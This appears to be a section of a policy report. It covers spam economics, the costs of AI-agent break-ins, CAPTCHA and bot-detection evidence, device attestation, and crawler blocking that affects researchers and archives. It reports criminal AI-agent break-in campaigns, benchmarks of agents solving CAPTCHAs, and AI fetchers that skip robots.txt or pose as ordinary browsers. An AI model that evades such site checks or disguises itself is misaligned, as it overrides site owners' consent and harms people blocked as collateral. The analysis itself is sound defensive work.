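Around 2012, 88% of the world's email was spam, according to figures cited in Pearson's *The economics of spam*. By 2025 the share was 45%, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. The two figures may come from different methods, so the true fall could be larger or smaller.

Spam's share of email can also fall without the number of spam messages falling. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of close to 300 billion emails of all kinds a day. If that total includes spam and still roughly holds, a 45% share would be about 135 billion spam messages a day. Spammers may be sending as much as they did in 2008, even though most people see very little of it.

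One of the largest known drops in email traffic came from stopping a single big spam operation. When the authorities or other companies took it down in 2009, world email traffic fell by a third, Conversable Economist reports. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop agent attacks at their source.

### When an attempt pays

Email is cheap enough to send that a spammer can make money even if almost everyone ignores the message. An attempt pays when:

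chance of success × value of a success > cost of an attempt

Both the filters and the restrictions act on this condition. A filter lowers the chance of success, and a charge raises the cost.

For years, nobody outside the spam business knew how often spam succeeded. Kanich and colleagues measured this by infiltrating the Storm botnet, whose controllers sent orders through intermediate computers. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which served as intermediaries. They changed the links in some of the spam passing through these machines so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website.

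The copy of the pharmacy site let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error at checkout, before asking for any payment details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They argued that the experiment reduced harm, because the same people would have received the spam anyway.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, Storm tried to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails, and receiving servers accepted about 82.7 million. The site got 10,522 visits that appeared to come from people, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, or about $98 each.

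That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails, or $7.86 in sales per million. A spammer working on commission would have kept about half, or roughly $4. The going rate for sending a million messages was a little under $80. At that price the campaign would have lost about $76 per million emails.

Yet Storm kept sending spam. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid only to develop and run the botnet, which the researchers guess cost about as much as two or three good programmers. The experiment covered around 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest sold at the same rate all year, total sales would have been about $3.5 million, though the researchers warn that 28 sales are a weak basis for this estimate. They also doubt that the profit margin was large, and a thin margin would make spammers sensitive to any new cost.

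### What a one-cent charge would do

A charge of one cent per email would have cost the campaign almost $3.5 million to make $2,731.88 in sales.

The same calculation gives a very different result for break-ins. The criminal campaign of autumn 2026 spent about $5,000 on AI models to try to break into about 1,200 sites and succeeded at about 100, according to Claims Journal. The table compares break-ins with spam, using the market price for sending spam.

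| | Pharmacy spam, 2008 | Break-ins, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 347.6 million emails | about 1,200 sites |
| Successes | 28 sales | about 100 break-ins |
| Chance of success | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 12 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.00008 | $4.17 |
| Value needed per success to break even | $993 | $50 |
| Value needed with a one-cent charge | about $125,000 | $50.12 |

The one-cent charge adds 12 cents to the cost of a successful break-in. Nobody knows what the hacker earned, but it would not take much income to recover $50 in model costs. The card thefts that Gambit Security documented averaged at least 24,000 records per company. Sold for a cent each, those records would have brought in at least $240 per company.

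At these success rates, a break-in worth $10,000 would stop being profitable only if each attempt cost $833, which is far more than any shop could charge its visitors.

Charging for every page request would hurt attackers more, because an agent makes many requests while probing one site. At one cent per request, the agents that sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site in June would have owed over $2,000. But a person who opens 50 pages a day would owe more than $180 a year, and a researcher's crawler that fetches a million pages would owe $10,000.

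Repairs make attacks less profitable by lowering their success rate. If better security had cut the hacker's success rate from 1 in 12 to 1 in 1,200, each break-in would have had to earn $5,000 instead of $50 to break even. A charge would have to exceed $400 per attempt to have the same effect.

Even for spam, the one-cent charge is an idealised case. Lucrative frauds would survive it, because a scam that takes $1,000 from one recipient in 10,000 earns an average of ten cents per message. The charge also has to fall on the spammer, who could use a botnet to make the owners of hijacked computers pay it.

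### Why email has no postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that the sender's computer do a calculation for each message instead of the sender paying a fee, as Laurie and Clayton (2004) recount. Someone sending a few emails would hardly notice, but a spammer would run out of computing time. Some websites now use holding pages based on the same idea against crawlers.

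In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, Laurie and Clayton argue that the idea fails for email. Some spammers earn enough from each sale to buy the computers they need, and others can use hijacked ones. A calculation long enough to stop them would also stop honest senders. Only 1.56% of the honest senders in their data sent more than 250 emails a day, and some of those were mailing lists, which a scheme could exempt. But 13% exceeded the equivalent hourly rate of 11 emails, because people, unlike spammers, don't spread their email evenly over 24 hours. According to CircleID, Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable.

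Another approach is to make it harder for spammers to collect their money. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, who recommend intervening in payment processing. Customers of pharmacies advertised by spam have to pay, so pressure on the companies that handle card payments could hurt a spam campaign without blocking anyone's mail. Such pressure would do less against a hacker who demands a ransom in cryptocurrency or wants the data for himself.

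### Who still runs a mail server

Email survived, but large companies now handle more of it. Liu and colleagues tracked which company received the mail for each of 93,538 popular domains. Between 2017 and 2021, the top five companies' share of these domains grew from 40.1% to 49.0%, and the share of domains that ran their own server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Two of the top five, ProofPoint and Mimecast, sell email security rather than mailboxes, which suggests that fear of malicious mail explains part of the shift.

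Berezin finds the same trend with a looser definition of running one's own server. By his count, the share of popular domains running their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google and Microsoft together received mail for 38.6%. His early figures come from a different list of popular sites, and his method can mistake some outside services for a domain's own server, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

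Google and Microsoft look less dominant in wider samples. They handle mail for 21.6% of all domains that receive it, according to DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026). Most of the other domains probably belong to small businesses whose web host included email. In *Who is "really" running email?*, Toorop instead counted how often computers looked up each mail server. Microsoft's Outlook accounted for 14.6% of those look-ups, Google for 11.1%, and servers under the domain's own name for 14.4%. He also cites a study of five European countries' domains, in which the top provider for each country was a local company.

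Spam is one cause of the concentration. A large provider sees more spam and can spread the cost of filtering it over more users. The working-paper version of Rao and Reiley's study says these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few companies. Convenience must have played a part too, since many businesses want email that comes with a calendar and technical support.

Much of the cost of fighting spam falls on its recipients. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The losses would be much higher if companies did not spend money on filters.

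### Whether small servers get their mail delivered

Anyone may still run a mail server, but getting other servers to accept its mail takes more work than it used to. Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues report in *Not that Simple* that the number of email-related technical standards has grown from under 100 to nearly 500 in two decades. Keeping up is easier for a large company, which can assign a team to the job, than for a family that relies on whichever member likes computers.

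Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his own email server after 23 years. He writes that the problem affects more than hobbyists, and that his doctor's appointment messages and his bank's withdrawal alerts also go to spam. Juvonen signed up for Gmail's and Outlook's tools for diagnosing such problems, but they showed him no data because he sent too little mail. Migadu, a small provider he quotes, says some servers rejected its correctly configured mail because it sent too little. A new sender can hardly build a reputation if receivers reject its first few messages.

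Some obstacles are easier to overcome. In *email self-hosting*, a reader's comment on LWN, fest3er (2025) describes a home mail server that worked except with a few receivers, such as Yahoo. Those receivers wanted the server's internet address to point back to its name, and the internet provider was reluctant to set this up. Moving to a rented server for $60 a year solved the problem. However, people whose mail still disappears without an error message may never find out what to fix.

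Other people report running their own servers for 15 or 35 years with hardly any trouble. Many of them have kept the same domain for years, which probably helps. We can't use these accounts to estimate how often mail from small servers goes missing, since the people with the worst problems have the most reason to write about them. But they show that following the published rules isn't always enough, and that success can depend on an address's history before its current owner got it.

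### Whether operators ever lifted a restriction

Some individual senders get off blocklists. The computers that Kanich and colleagues followed typically went on and off the Composite Blocking List five times, mostly because of what looked like glitches in the list. Berezin says that Microsoft sometimes removes small senders from its internal list when they fill in a form, but that others get a standard reply or none. The blocklist SPEWS shut down, but mail servers kept using other lists.

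The general restrictions have lasted. Open relays have not become normal again, and many cloud companies still block port 25 unless a customer asks them to open it. Google and Yahoo added their bulk-sender rules after spam's share of email had already fallen a long way. A provider that relaxed its defences would risk more spam for its own users, while most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers. Operators of websites and package registries will face much the same choice once they have shut out unknown agents.

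Email also kept much of its openness. You can still write to a stranger without proving your identity, paying or asking permission, and many providers offer free accounts. Most of the restrictions apply to the machines that send mail, so people who use a big provider rarely notice them, but it is harder to run your own mail server.

### How far the comparison goes

The flood of junk packages at RubyGems looked a lot like spam because it consisted of thousands of attempts that each took little effort. Email's history suggests that a registry's limit on sign-ups might become permanent, and that small registries might end up paying a larger company to tell them whom to trust.

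The comparison with spam is much weaker for break-ins. If seven spam messages in 100,000 reach an inbox, the user deletes them. An agent that can try 100,000 times needs to succeed only once to steal a company's customer records. A mail server can also put a doubtful message in a spam folder, where the recipient can retrieve it later. A website usually has to answer or block a request immediately, and its owner can't take back a stolen file.

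The break-even condition assumes that the attacker cares about money. OpenAI's test agents weren't trying to make any, and the company was paying for their computing. A charge might have stopped them if they had no way to pay it. Otherwise they would probably have kept trying until they ran out of budget or someone at OpenAI noticed the spending.

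## Can sites tell people, useful bots and attackers apart? Evidence from CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A website has to judge a visitor from a request, the browser that sent it and perhaps a few seconds of mouse movement, whereas a mail filter can read a whole message before deciding where to put it. These clues still expose many simple scripts, but they are much worse at separating a person from a capable AI agent, and they don't show what either intends to do. A useful bot can identify itself with a signature, but an attacker has no reason to be honest about its purpose.

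As programs improved, sites demanded more from all visitors: harder puzzles, a record of their behaviour, some of their computer's processing time and, most recently, an approved phone.

### Puzzles that programs learned to solve

CAPTCHAs became common around 2003. Early ones showed distorted letters, and sites treated a correct answer as evidence that the visitor was a person. When programs became able to read the letters, sites switched to pictures, and later to sliders and jigsaw pieces that the visitor drags into place.

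By 2023 bots were outperforming people on several common types of CAPTCHA. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) tested more than 1,400 people, who took an average of 3.6 to 42.7 seconds depending on the type. On distorted text, they were right 50–84% of the time when capitalization counted. Bots scored 85–100% and were usually much faster. The exception was the image version of Google's reCAPTCHA, which took people and bots about 18 seconds each.

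*Dazed & Confused* (2023) studied more than 3,600 real users of reCAPTCHAv2 over 13 months. Users got better at the checkbox version with practice, but solving time varied with their level of education, which is a drawback in a test meant to tell people from bots. The paper concluded that sites should stop using reCAPTCHAv2.

AI agents then caught up on newer puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) left out distorted text and still images because simple models could already solve them. On its 20 harder types, the best agent solved 40% and people solved 93%. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle on uncluttered pages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest agent solved 9.4%. The two tests used different puzzles, so comparing their scores doesn't measure progress exactly, but agents clearly improved.

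Sites could still make CAPTCHAs somewhat harder for agents. The agents in the 2026 test did worse on cluttered pages, and worse again when passing required a plausible record of clicks and drags as well as a correct answer. Even Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order. But an attacker can usually try again, and if attempts are independent, a 55.5% chance of success on each becomes 91% within three. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the test.

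*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes 27 new formats meant to be trivial for people to solve by intuition but to make an agent plan far too much. It also reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 can now solve "Bingo", an earlier type that used to be hard for programs. Agents may well become able to solve the new formats too.

Attackers didn't need AI to get past CAPTCHAs, because they could pay people to solve them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) found services selling human solutions for about $1 per thousand. A CAPTCHA therefore works like a charge of about a tenth of a cent. Like the one-cent charge on email, it would ruin a pharmacy spammer but hardly affect someone breaking into online shops.

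If an honest visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, a 20-second puzzle takes about eight cents' worth of it, roughly 80 times what the attacker pays.

### Scoring behaviour in the background

Many sites now show puzzles only to visitors who look suspicious, and most people pass without noticing anything. Cloudflare, for instance, scores how likely a request is to be automated, using known browser characteristics, small tests that run in the browser and a machine-learning model. In July 2026 Google began previewing rules that trigger a challenge based on a visitor's risk score, internet address, network or browser name (Google Cloud, *Fraud Defense release notes*).

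An agent can weaken these signals by using the same browser as a person. In Xu and Li's shopping experiment, agents and scripts that used the same tools had identical network fingerprints, which are patterns in how a program sets up its connection. Ordinary Chrome's fingerprint also matched those of several automated visitors. Visit length did distinguish the scripts from the other visitors, since a typical script visit lasted about 4 seconds, compared with 39 for a person and 44 for an agent. However, a programmer can slow a script down with one line of code.

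Page movements were more informative, and the experiment misclassified no human visitors, but it included only four people. Even if their 24 visits were independent, a detector that wrongly flags one human visit in ten would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues' *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that little is known about how well existing anti-bot tools work against agents.

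Behaviour scoring also conflicts with privacy. The details that help a site recognise a bot can help an advertiser recognise a person, so some browsers hide them. But people who hide more of these details also look more like bots. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, says people who use private windows or a VPN (a service that hides their internet address) now meet repeated CAPTCHAs, registration walls and block pages.

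### What a 2% error rate does

Suppose 10,000 people and programs visit a site and 1% of them are hostile. Even a detector that catches 99% of the hostile visitors and wrongly flags only 2% of the others would block 198 innocent visitors and 99 attackers.

| | 1% hostile | 30% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile visitors | 100 | 3,000 |
| Attackers stopped | 99 | 2,970 |
| Attackers missed | 1 | 30 |
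| Innocent visitors | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Innocent visitors turned away | 198 | 140 |
| Innocent share of everyone turned away | 67% | 4.5% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. When hostile visitors are rare, even a small error rate makes it block more innocent visitors than hostile ones. To reduce the innocent share of blocked visitors to 10% in the first column, the detector could block only 11 innocent visitors, or one in 900.

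So the same tool can be sensible on one page and harmful on another. A sign-up form may get mostly hostile traffic during a flood like the one at RubyGems, but an encyclopedia article on an ordinary day probably doesn't. If an operator responds to an attack on the sign-up form by switching on a detector for the whole site, it will turn away many readers on the other pages and stop very few attackers there.

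A site can turn away fewer innocent visitors by giving everyone it flags a puzzle instead of blocking them. In the first column, that would let in most of the 198 innocent visitors. But if the attackers' agents solved the puzzle as often as Opus 4.6 solved those in the 2026 test, about 89 of the 99 attackers would get in too.

The errors won't be spread evenly either. If all 198 fell on the 5% of innocent visitors who use privacy tools or unusual devices, 40% of that group would be locked out, while the other innocent visitors would notice no errors. The operator may not notice the problem either. In May 2026 Google advised developers using its iPhone software to adjust their settings if they saw many false positives, but a customer who can't get past the check may leave without complaining.

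### Who gets blocked by mistake

Tor users are an old example of people being blocked for what others did. Tor hides where people are by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers, so many strangers reach a site from the same address. If one of them misbehaves and the site blocks the address, it blocks them all. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) found that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular sites either blocked Tor users or gave them worse service. Some of those sites had probably seen abuse from Tor addresses.

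People in poorer countries have a similar problem without choosing it. Internet addresses are scarcer there, so networks often put many customers behind one address. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that these shared addresses were about three times as likely to be rate-limited as others, although their traffic was no more likely to be automated. A family on a cheap phone connection can therefore lose access because of what a stranger on the same network does.

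Visual puzzles shut out blind people, and the usual alternative is to type out distorted speech. Bigham and Cavender's *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs* (2009) tested more than 150 people and found the audio versions clearly harder and slower than the visual ones, for both blind and sighted users. Other disabled people depend on software that operates the browser for them. At *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), a meeting of the web standards body W3C, a Google engineer called such software critical but regretted that it was also the first way people could automate a browser. A site that blocks anything that looks automated may therefore block a person using a screen reader.

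New tests can have the same flaw. In July 2026 Google was trying out a reCAPTCHA that films the visitor's hand making gestures such as a wave. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) reports that people who can't complete this test get an older visual or audio challenge instead. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reports that testers had already beaten the hand check with a stock photo.

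### Making the visitor's computer work

Holding pages make every visitor's computer do a small calculation, without trying to recognise people. With Anubis, the best-known tool of this kind, the browser tries numbers until one of them, combined with a code from the site, produces a result that begins with four zeros. This takes about 65,000 attempts on average. The site then lets the browser in for a week.

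In *Anubis* (August 2025), the security researcher Ormandy calculated how much computing time this would take a crawler. He assumed that 11,508 sites used the tool, one for each person who had bookmarked the project on GitHub. One of Google's free virtual machines could try about two million numbers a second, so it would need six minutes to earn a week's access to all the sites.

His estimate assumes that the crawler keeps its passes. A crude crawler that throws them away would have to solve a new problem for every page, but a million pages would still take the free machine less than nine hours. An attacker could also write the solver in a faster programming language than the one browsers run, and so solve each problem in less time than a reader would need. Laurie and Clayton had found much the same weakness twenty years earlier in proposals to make email senders solve similar problems.

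Anubis helped for a while, mainly because many crawlers couldn't run the calculation. Scrappey, a scraping company with an interest in the subject, reports that the code-hosting site Codeberg found Anubis stopped most scraping for several months. By August 2025, many of the bots could do the calculation.

The burden falls on people who have old phones, use text-only browsers or switch off JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs. Ormandy couldn't open the Linux kernel's mailing list because he wasn't using a desktop browser. He wrote a short program that solved the problem in 0.017 seconds.

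### Certifying the device

The next step is probably device attestation, in which a phone or computer proves to a website that it runs approved software. Cory Doctorow's Pluralistic essay *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* explains that the proof comes from a separate chip or a walled-off part of the main processor. The owner can't alter this hardware, so they can't make it give false information about the device.

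Google proposed a version for the web in 2023 under the name Web Environment Integrity. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, describe how it would have worked:

1. The web page requests a token from an attester, usually the maker of the operating system. The request includes a code tied to what the visitor is doing, so that a thief can't use the token for something else.
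2. The attester decides whether it considers the device trustworthy, and signs a token with its verdict.
3. The page passes the token to the website's server.
4. The server checks the signature with the attester's public key, then decides how to treat the visitor.

The token would have contained the attester's name and verdict, but no number that identified the device. Google hadn't decided whether it should also contain the browser's name.

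Attestation does not prove that a person is present, because an agent operating a genuine phone would get the same token as the phone's owner. It makes abuse harder mainly because approved devices cost money, whereas a program can create new browser identities for free.

### Why Google dropped it

The main danger, which the proposal itself acknowledged, was that a site could require a token and so refuse every operating system it didn't recognise, and perhaps every browser it disliked. EFF's *WEI?* objected that this would make it harder to launch a new browser.

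Google had suggested a safeguard called a holdback. On a small share of visits, an approved device would behave as if it couldn't supply a token. A site that required tokens would then lose some customers with approved devices, which would discourage it from requiring them. But the holdback would also prevent a bank from blocking every unapproved device, which removed much of the proposal's value as a security check.

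At the W3C meeting in September 2023, Google conceded that the holdback didn't go far enough. Browser makers and users had no incentive to keep it, and users could override it. Google said it was essential not to ship anything that required particular browsers. In November, Google dropped the proposal for web browsers and kept a narrower version for web content embedded in Android apps. OSnews quotes the company as saying it had no plans to extend the narrower version beyond embedded media.

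### What exists in 2026

Attestation is still used elsewhere. Since 2022, Apple's devices have been able to give websites one-time tokens as evidence that the device is genuine, without letting sites link a person's visits together. Mozilla praises the privacy design but objects that only people who accept Apple's rules about software can get the tokens.

App makers can use a Google service called Play Integrity to check Android phones. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's app stopped working for drivers whose phones run GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android that many people choose for its security. According to the wiki, the Android app for the EU's digital identity wallet also requires the check, so a person's operating system can determine whether they can carry government documents on their phone.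 The stricter levels of the check require Android 13 or later, which also excludes older phones.

In April 2026 Google brought something close to attestation back to the web through reCAPTCHA, with a check in which a visitor scans a QR code with a phone instead of solving a puzzle. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived help page from October 2025 that already listed the phone requirements. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's background software, and fail by default without it. The check also works with iPhones.

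Doctorow considers this as bad as the 2023 proposal, but for now it is milder in one respect, because anyone who can't complete the check, such as a GrapheneOS user, can solve a visual or audio puzzle instead. Google describes the check as experimental, and this alternative may not last. Google's release notes call the QR code "AI-resistant", and a site that adopts it because agents can solve the puzzles will be tempted to remove them.

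If sites started requiring an approved device, independent browsers and operating systems would need Google's or Apple's approval to be of much use. A student could still write a new browser, but its users might be unable to log in to their bank or buy a train ticket. Desktop Linux users might need a second, approved device to read a page. Even Mozilla, which opposes attestation for websites, was adding Play Integrity support to Firefox for Android in June 2026 (Sneddon, 2026, *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks*).

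The benefit could be modest. Suppose an attacker buys phones for $100 apiece and each approves 100 visits a day for a year. The hardware would cost about $2.74 per thousand visits, not far above the old price of human CAPTCHA solving. Limiting each phone to ten visits a day would raise this to about $27, but it would also inconvenience families that share one phone.

### Limiting visits without identifying visitors

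Mozilla thinks sites are trying to learn more about visitors than they need to. Most bulk abuse depends on a program repeating an action thousands of times, so a site could admit both people and agents if it knew that each was staying within a reasonable limit. The hard part is stopping one visitor from posing as thousands of new ones.

Its proposed system, PACT, relies on things that are hard to acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. A company that already knows you would give your browser some anonymous endorsements. The browser could exchange one for a credential that works at a particular site or group of sites. The site could check that your credential is valid and that you are under its limit, but it would not learn your name or who endorsed you. It could raise the credential's balance after good behaviour or lower it after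 abuse, without seeing the balance or linking your visits.

An AI agent could use its owner's credential and count towards the owner's limit, or the company running the agent could vouch for it. This credential system would be fairer to GrapheneOS users than a rule requiring approved phones, because a VPN company or a newspaper could endorse them. It resembles a personhood credential but doesn't require anyone to prove that they are a unique human.

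PACT is still a rough design, which Mozilla worked on with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others at a workshop in May 2026. Mozilla says it needs serious privacy and security analysis. Since a site can't see who endorsed a newcomer, it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, set to suit the least reliable endorser it accepts. People without a suitable account would have to go back to CAPTCHAs or sign-up forms.

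Like other rules based on conduct, PACT would do more against bulk abuse than against break-ins, though sites that share credentials could all block an attacker once one of them noticed the attack. An agent that had stolen a well-behaved person's credential would start with that person's good standing.

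## Who loses when sites shut out scrapers? Evidence from researchers, archives and small crawlers

Since 2023, tens of thousands of websites have told AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The refusals also affect researchers, archives and small search companies, which read the web in bulk for other reasons. These groups are easier to shut out than a determined AI company because most of them identify their crawlers truthfully and obey sites' rules.

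### Why sites turned against crawlers

For almost 30 years, sites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent readers back, and those readers looked at adverts or bought subscriptions. AI companies send back far fewer. Cloudflare counts how many pages each company's crawlers request for every visitor the company refers to a site. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, collects the figures:

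| Company | Pages crawled per visitor returned, 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,000 in January, 38,000 in July | below 2,000 |
| OpenAI | about 1,100 in July | high hundreds |
| Perplexity | 194 in July | about 190 |
| Google | – | about 5 |

These ratios probably exaggerate the imbalance, since visits from links in phone apps often carry no record of where they came from. Anthropic's ratio fell in 2026 as the company divided its traffic among several named crawlers, so some of the improvement may be due to relabelling. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the issue, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. Still, only a very large error could explain a gap of several hundred to one.

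Wikipedia carries no adverts and anyone may copy its articles, so its complaint is instead about the cost of serving pages. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth for downloading pictures and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. Bots made 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, but it has to serve rarely read pages from a core data centre, which is more expensive. Crawlers request more of these pages because they read everything, while people tend to read the same few articles.

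The extra load left Wikimedia with less spare capacity for surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The three engineers say their systems should have coped with the surge.

A Wikipedia editor called HaeB replied that Wikimedia was partly to blame. People can download Wikipedia's text in one large file, but for over a decade there had been no such file for the pictures, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had no approved way to get it. Mueller answered that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk, because their makers prefer one tool that works on every site.

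Wikimedia then asked automated users to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. If the 144 million files average four megabytes each, copying them at that speed would take nearly six years. Anyone starting an independent copy would need a special arrangement with Wikimedia.

Small open-source projects have the same problem and less money to deal with it. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) points out that suing an AI company isn't practical for them. Some put up proof-of-work pages instead.

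### How many sites refuse

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues documented the first wave of sites refusing AI crawlers by examining 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text that robots.txt files closed to AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than 25% for the most actively maintained domains. Sites' terms of service restricted far more text, including 45% of one collection, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

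Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, looked at the million most visited sites in September 2025. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, was refused by 10.6% of them, and by 25.2% of the top thousand. But 4% also refused Google's search crawler, so some of these sites probably don't want any crawlers. Refusals were rare among shops (4%) and common among news outlets (34.2%).

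Companies that want attention rarely block AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026. Only 18 (3.2%) disallowed a crawler that gathers training data, and three disallowed an AI search crawler. The researchers sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their method in advance and published the data. A young software company mostly publishes marketing and instructions, which it would be glad to have chatbots repeat.

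All these studies count sites' requests to stay away, which some visitors ignore. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they controlled, then checked who had visited (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's and xAI's never seemed to request the file. The test sites allowed all visitors, so no fetcher disobeyed a refusal, but a fetcher can't obey a file it hasn't read. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page.

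xAI's fetcher was also hard to recognise. It called itself an ordinary browser, sent a median of six requests per question, and used addresses on more than a thousand networks.

### Blocking by default, and charging

Cloudflare's default block on AI crawlers, which covers new customers' sites, is stronger than a request. On the day it began, 1 July 2025, the company also introduced a way to charge crawlers instead, which Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes:

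1. The site's owner sets one price per page for the whole site, and decides whether each crawler may enter free, must pay or may not enter.
2. The crawler's maker registers with Cloudflare and signs every request, so that nobody else can run up a bill in its name.
3. When the crawler asks for a page that costs money, Cloudflare sends back the price and a "payment required" code, 402, which web engineers had reserved long ago and hardly used.
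4. The crawler asks again, agreeing to the price. It can skip this exchange by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page, adds up the charges, bills the crawler's maker and pays the owner.

When a site charges crawlers through Cloudflare, a crawler whose maker has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare can't get the page. The charge can therefore block a student's crawler, at least until the student registers.

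We don't know what prices site owners will settle on. In Chowdhury's sample price list, training crawlers pay a fifth of a cent per page. At that rate, a research project that needed a million pages would pay $2,000, which many grants could cover. A crawl of two billion pages would cost $4 million. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008, crawls at roughly this scale and gives the results away, so it would have no sales revenue to cover that cost.

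The charge doesn't fit AI search very well either. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep a fetched page and use it to answer other people, so one payment may cover many answers. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing payment for each use instead. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since AI services may cite one page in thousands of answers and fetch another repeatedly without ever using it.

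The same month, Cloudflare announced new defaults from 15 September 2026. On new customers' sites, they would allow search crawlers but block training crawlers and agents from pages with adverts. Existing free customers who left their settings alone would get the same rules, according to FutureCIO (2026). A crawler with several purposes would have to satisfy the rule for each. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a small site that kept the defaults might disappear from Google's results unless Google split its crawler in two.

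### Research that stopped

Social media companies used to let outside researchers collect public posts through an API, an interface that programs use to request data in bulk. In early 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access. Approved academics had been able to collect 10 million tweets a month for free, but the new bulk plans started at about $42,000 a month.

That autumn the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the change. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, according to Reuters. Many respondents also feared that X would sue them, so price wasn't the only obstacle. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer, but the survey is unusual in counting the work that a closure stopped.

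In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement holds a lot of data, but researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations don't qualify. Approval takes weeks, which is too long for a reporter checking a rumour on election night.

Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023 and cut off Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit discussions that many academic studies had relied on. It kept free access for approved academics. In 2024 it signed a deal, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, that gave Google access to the same discussions.

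Some of this work can resume if access returns, but researchers who track how a rumour spreads from day to day can't collect the missing months of posts later, because people delete their posts in the meantime.

### Gaps in the record

In January 2026, 241 news sites were refusing at least one crawler from the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) examined robots.txt files and found that the number had risen to 382 by May, including 342 local news outlets. Most belong to one of five big American newspaper groups, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, so decisions by a few companies may account for much of the increase.

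The publishers fear that AI companies will copy their articles from the archive, though none could show Deck and Tameez that this had happened. The fear is still reasonable, because publishers can't see who reads the archived copies, and an AI company they have turned away has an obvious reason to try the archive instead. The director of the Wayback Machine replies that it limits and monitors bulk downloading.

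People not yet born may lose the most when sites block archives. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 had vanished within a decade. Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* reports that the archive has saved roughly 15% of vanished pages, and each site that blocks it adds to what is already missing. A local paper's report of a council meeting may be the only account of it. If the paper blocks the archive, then closes and its website goes offline, it is too late to ask the publisher to allow a copy.

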